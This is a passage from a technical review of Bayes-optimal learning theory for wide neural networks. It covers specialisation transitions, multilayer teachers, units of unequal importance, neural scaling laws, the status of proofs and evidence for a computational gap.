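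Binary weights seem to make the search even harder. In the May experiments, with N = 150 and a sampler that changes the weights at random, runs specialised only if they started near the teacher. Random starts could get stuck at errors above even those of the universal branch. A polynomial-time algorithm called GAMP-RIE reaches that branch at every sample size. It combines message passing with a method for cleaning noisy matrices, and treats the cubic and higher parts as noise, so it can't specialise. Barbier and colleagues ask whether any polynomial-time algorithm can do better when P is proportional to N².

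The experiments are inconclusive when the second-layer weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Units with large second-layer weights affect the output more and specialise first, so specialisation happens through a long series of small transitions instead of one collective jump. At large sample sizes, Adam's error, halved for comparison with the theory, even fell below the universal branch.

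### More than one hidden layer

The October theory covers networks with two hidden layers, for functions without a quadratic part. The first layer specialises before the second, because the second layer's overlap with the teacher can affect the output only once the student has learned something about the first layer. The student can also partly learn the product of the two weight matrices without learning either factor, much as it can learn the quadratic table in a shallow network.

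With a second hidden layer, training from random weights can progress further towards specialisation. In networks with tanh units and both hidden layers half as wide as the input, Monte Carlo runs from random weights stalled with the first layer specialised but not the second. Only quite small networks, with N = 50, were seen moving on towards full specialisation. Adam stayed at the higher, universal error as N grew.

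For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues simplify the problem by removing the linear part as well. All layers then specialise at the same sample size, but the overlaps are lower in later layers, and deeper teachers need more examples per layer. Most of the simulations behind these results used only N = 50, and two of the points for three hidden layers used N = 30 because the sampler stayed stuck at its starting weights in larger networks.

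### Units of unequal importance

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derived the shallow theory in another way for functions without a quadratic part. They single out one hidden unit and treat the student's remaining uncertainty about all the others as Gaussian noise, much as the noise sensitivity calculation does for narrow committees. If the squares of the second-layer weights add up to 1, unit k is learnable when

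(P/N) vₖ² / (Δ + ε) > λ.

Here ε is the optimal error of the whole network. λ depends only on the hidden function and is about 19 for tanh(2h). As P grows, the units cross this threshold in order of importance, and each one's overlap jumps from zero to a large value.

In Nguyen and Barbier's main example, vₖ is proportional to 1/k, with N = 200, K = 100 and Δ = 0.01. At two samples per weight, solving the equations approximately gives only about 20 learnable units out of 100. This explains why, when they trained both with Adam, a student narrower than the teacher did better than a full-width student, which used its extra units to fit noise.

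More generally, if vₖ falls as k^(−β) with β above 1/2, the number of learnable units grows as (P/N)^(1/(2β)). The error is proportional to that number times N/P, so it falls as P^(1/(2β) − 1) until every unit is learnable and as 1/P afterwards. For β = 1, these rates are 1/√P and 1/P. Students of suitable width trained with Adam followed both rates fairly well, but the weakest 5% or so of the units remained unlearned at large sample sizes. This may be a computational limit or a result of the training settings, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

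The same paper finds that a student with two hidden layers learns neither layer until P is of the order of the number of first-layer weights. At that scale, the student abruptly starts to learn the first layer and the most important second-layer units at the same time.

### Proofs, assumptions and the evidence for a gap

Very little of this theory has been proved. A rigorous result for quadratic units with Gaussian weights matches the universal branch. The general formula can differ from this result when K is smaller than N, because its numerical solution wrongly favours a specialised state, although the free entropy is off by at most about 1%. Barbier and colleagues suspect that numerical errors or the approximate treatment of the matrices could be responsible.

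When there is no quadratic part, they conjecture that the formula for shallow networks is exact, and they have a partial proof for a special case. The main remaining assumption is that the outputs of the teacher and of sampled students are jointly Gaussian on new inputs. They checked this with N = 300 and K = 150, and the measured distribution agreed with the prediction to within about 1.5% on average. Nguyen and Barbier's derivation supports the formula, since it does not use replicas and gives the same equations when all units are about equally important. However, it also assumes Gaussian noise and overlaps that settle on fixed values, and Nguyen and Barbier do not prove either assumption in general.

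The simulations test the two branches better than they test the transition between them. A run that starts at the teacher's weights can remain in a metastable state, so its low error confirms the specialised branch but not the sample size at which that branch becomes more probable than the other. The 2026 simulations also don't independently test how many units are learnable, because their starting weights matched the teacher's for exactly the units predicted to be learnable.

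The evidence for a computational gap is mostly experimental. Two Monte Carlo samplers and Adam all fail or slow down sharply in networks with equal or discrete second-layer weights. Nguyen and Barbier also give a theoretical reason to expect the gap. For a purely cubic hidden function, finding one unit amid the noise from the others is equivalent to recovering a hidden direction from a noisy three-index table, a problem with a known gap between the statistical limit and what the best efficient algorithms achieve.

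Such tables also suggest where the gap should end. By the earlier estimate, tensor methods need of the order of KN^(3/2) examples. If this still holds when K is proportional to N, they need order N^(5/2) examples, or √N per weight. This is fewer than AMP needs in the large-K theory, where the lower bound is of order K²N, or N³ here. For wide committees, the unresolved range would then lie between order N² examples, where the data determine the units, and order N^(5/2).
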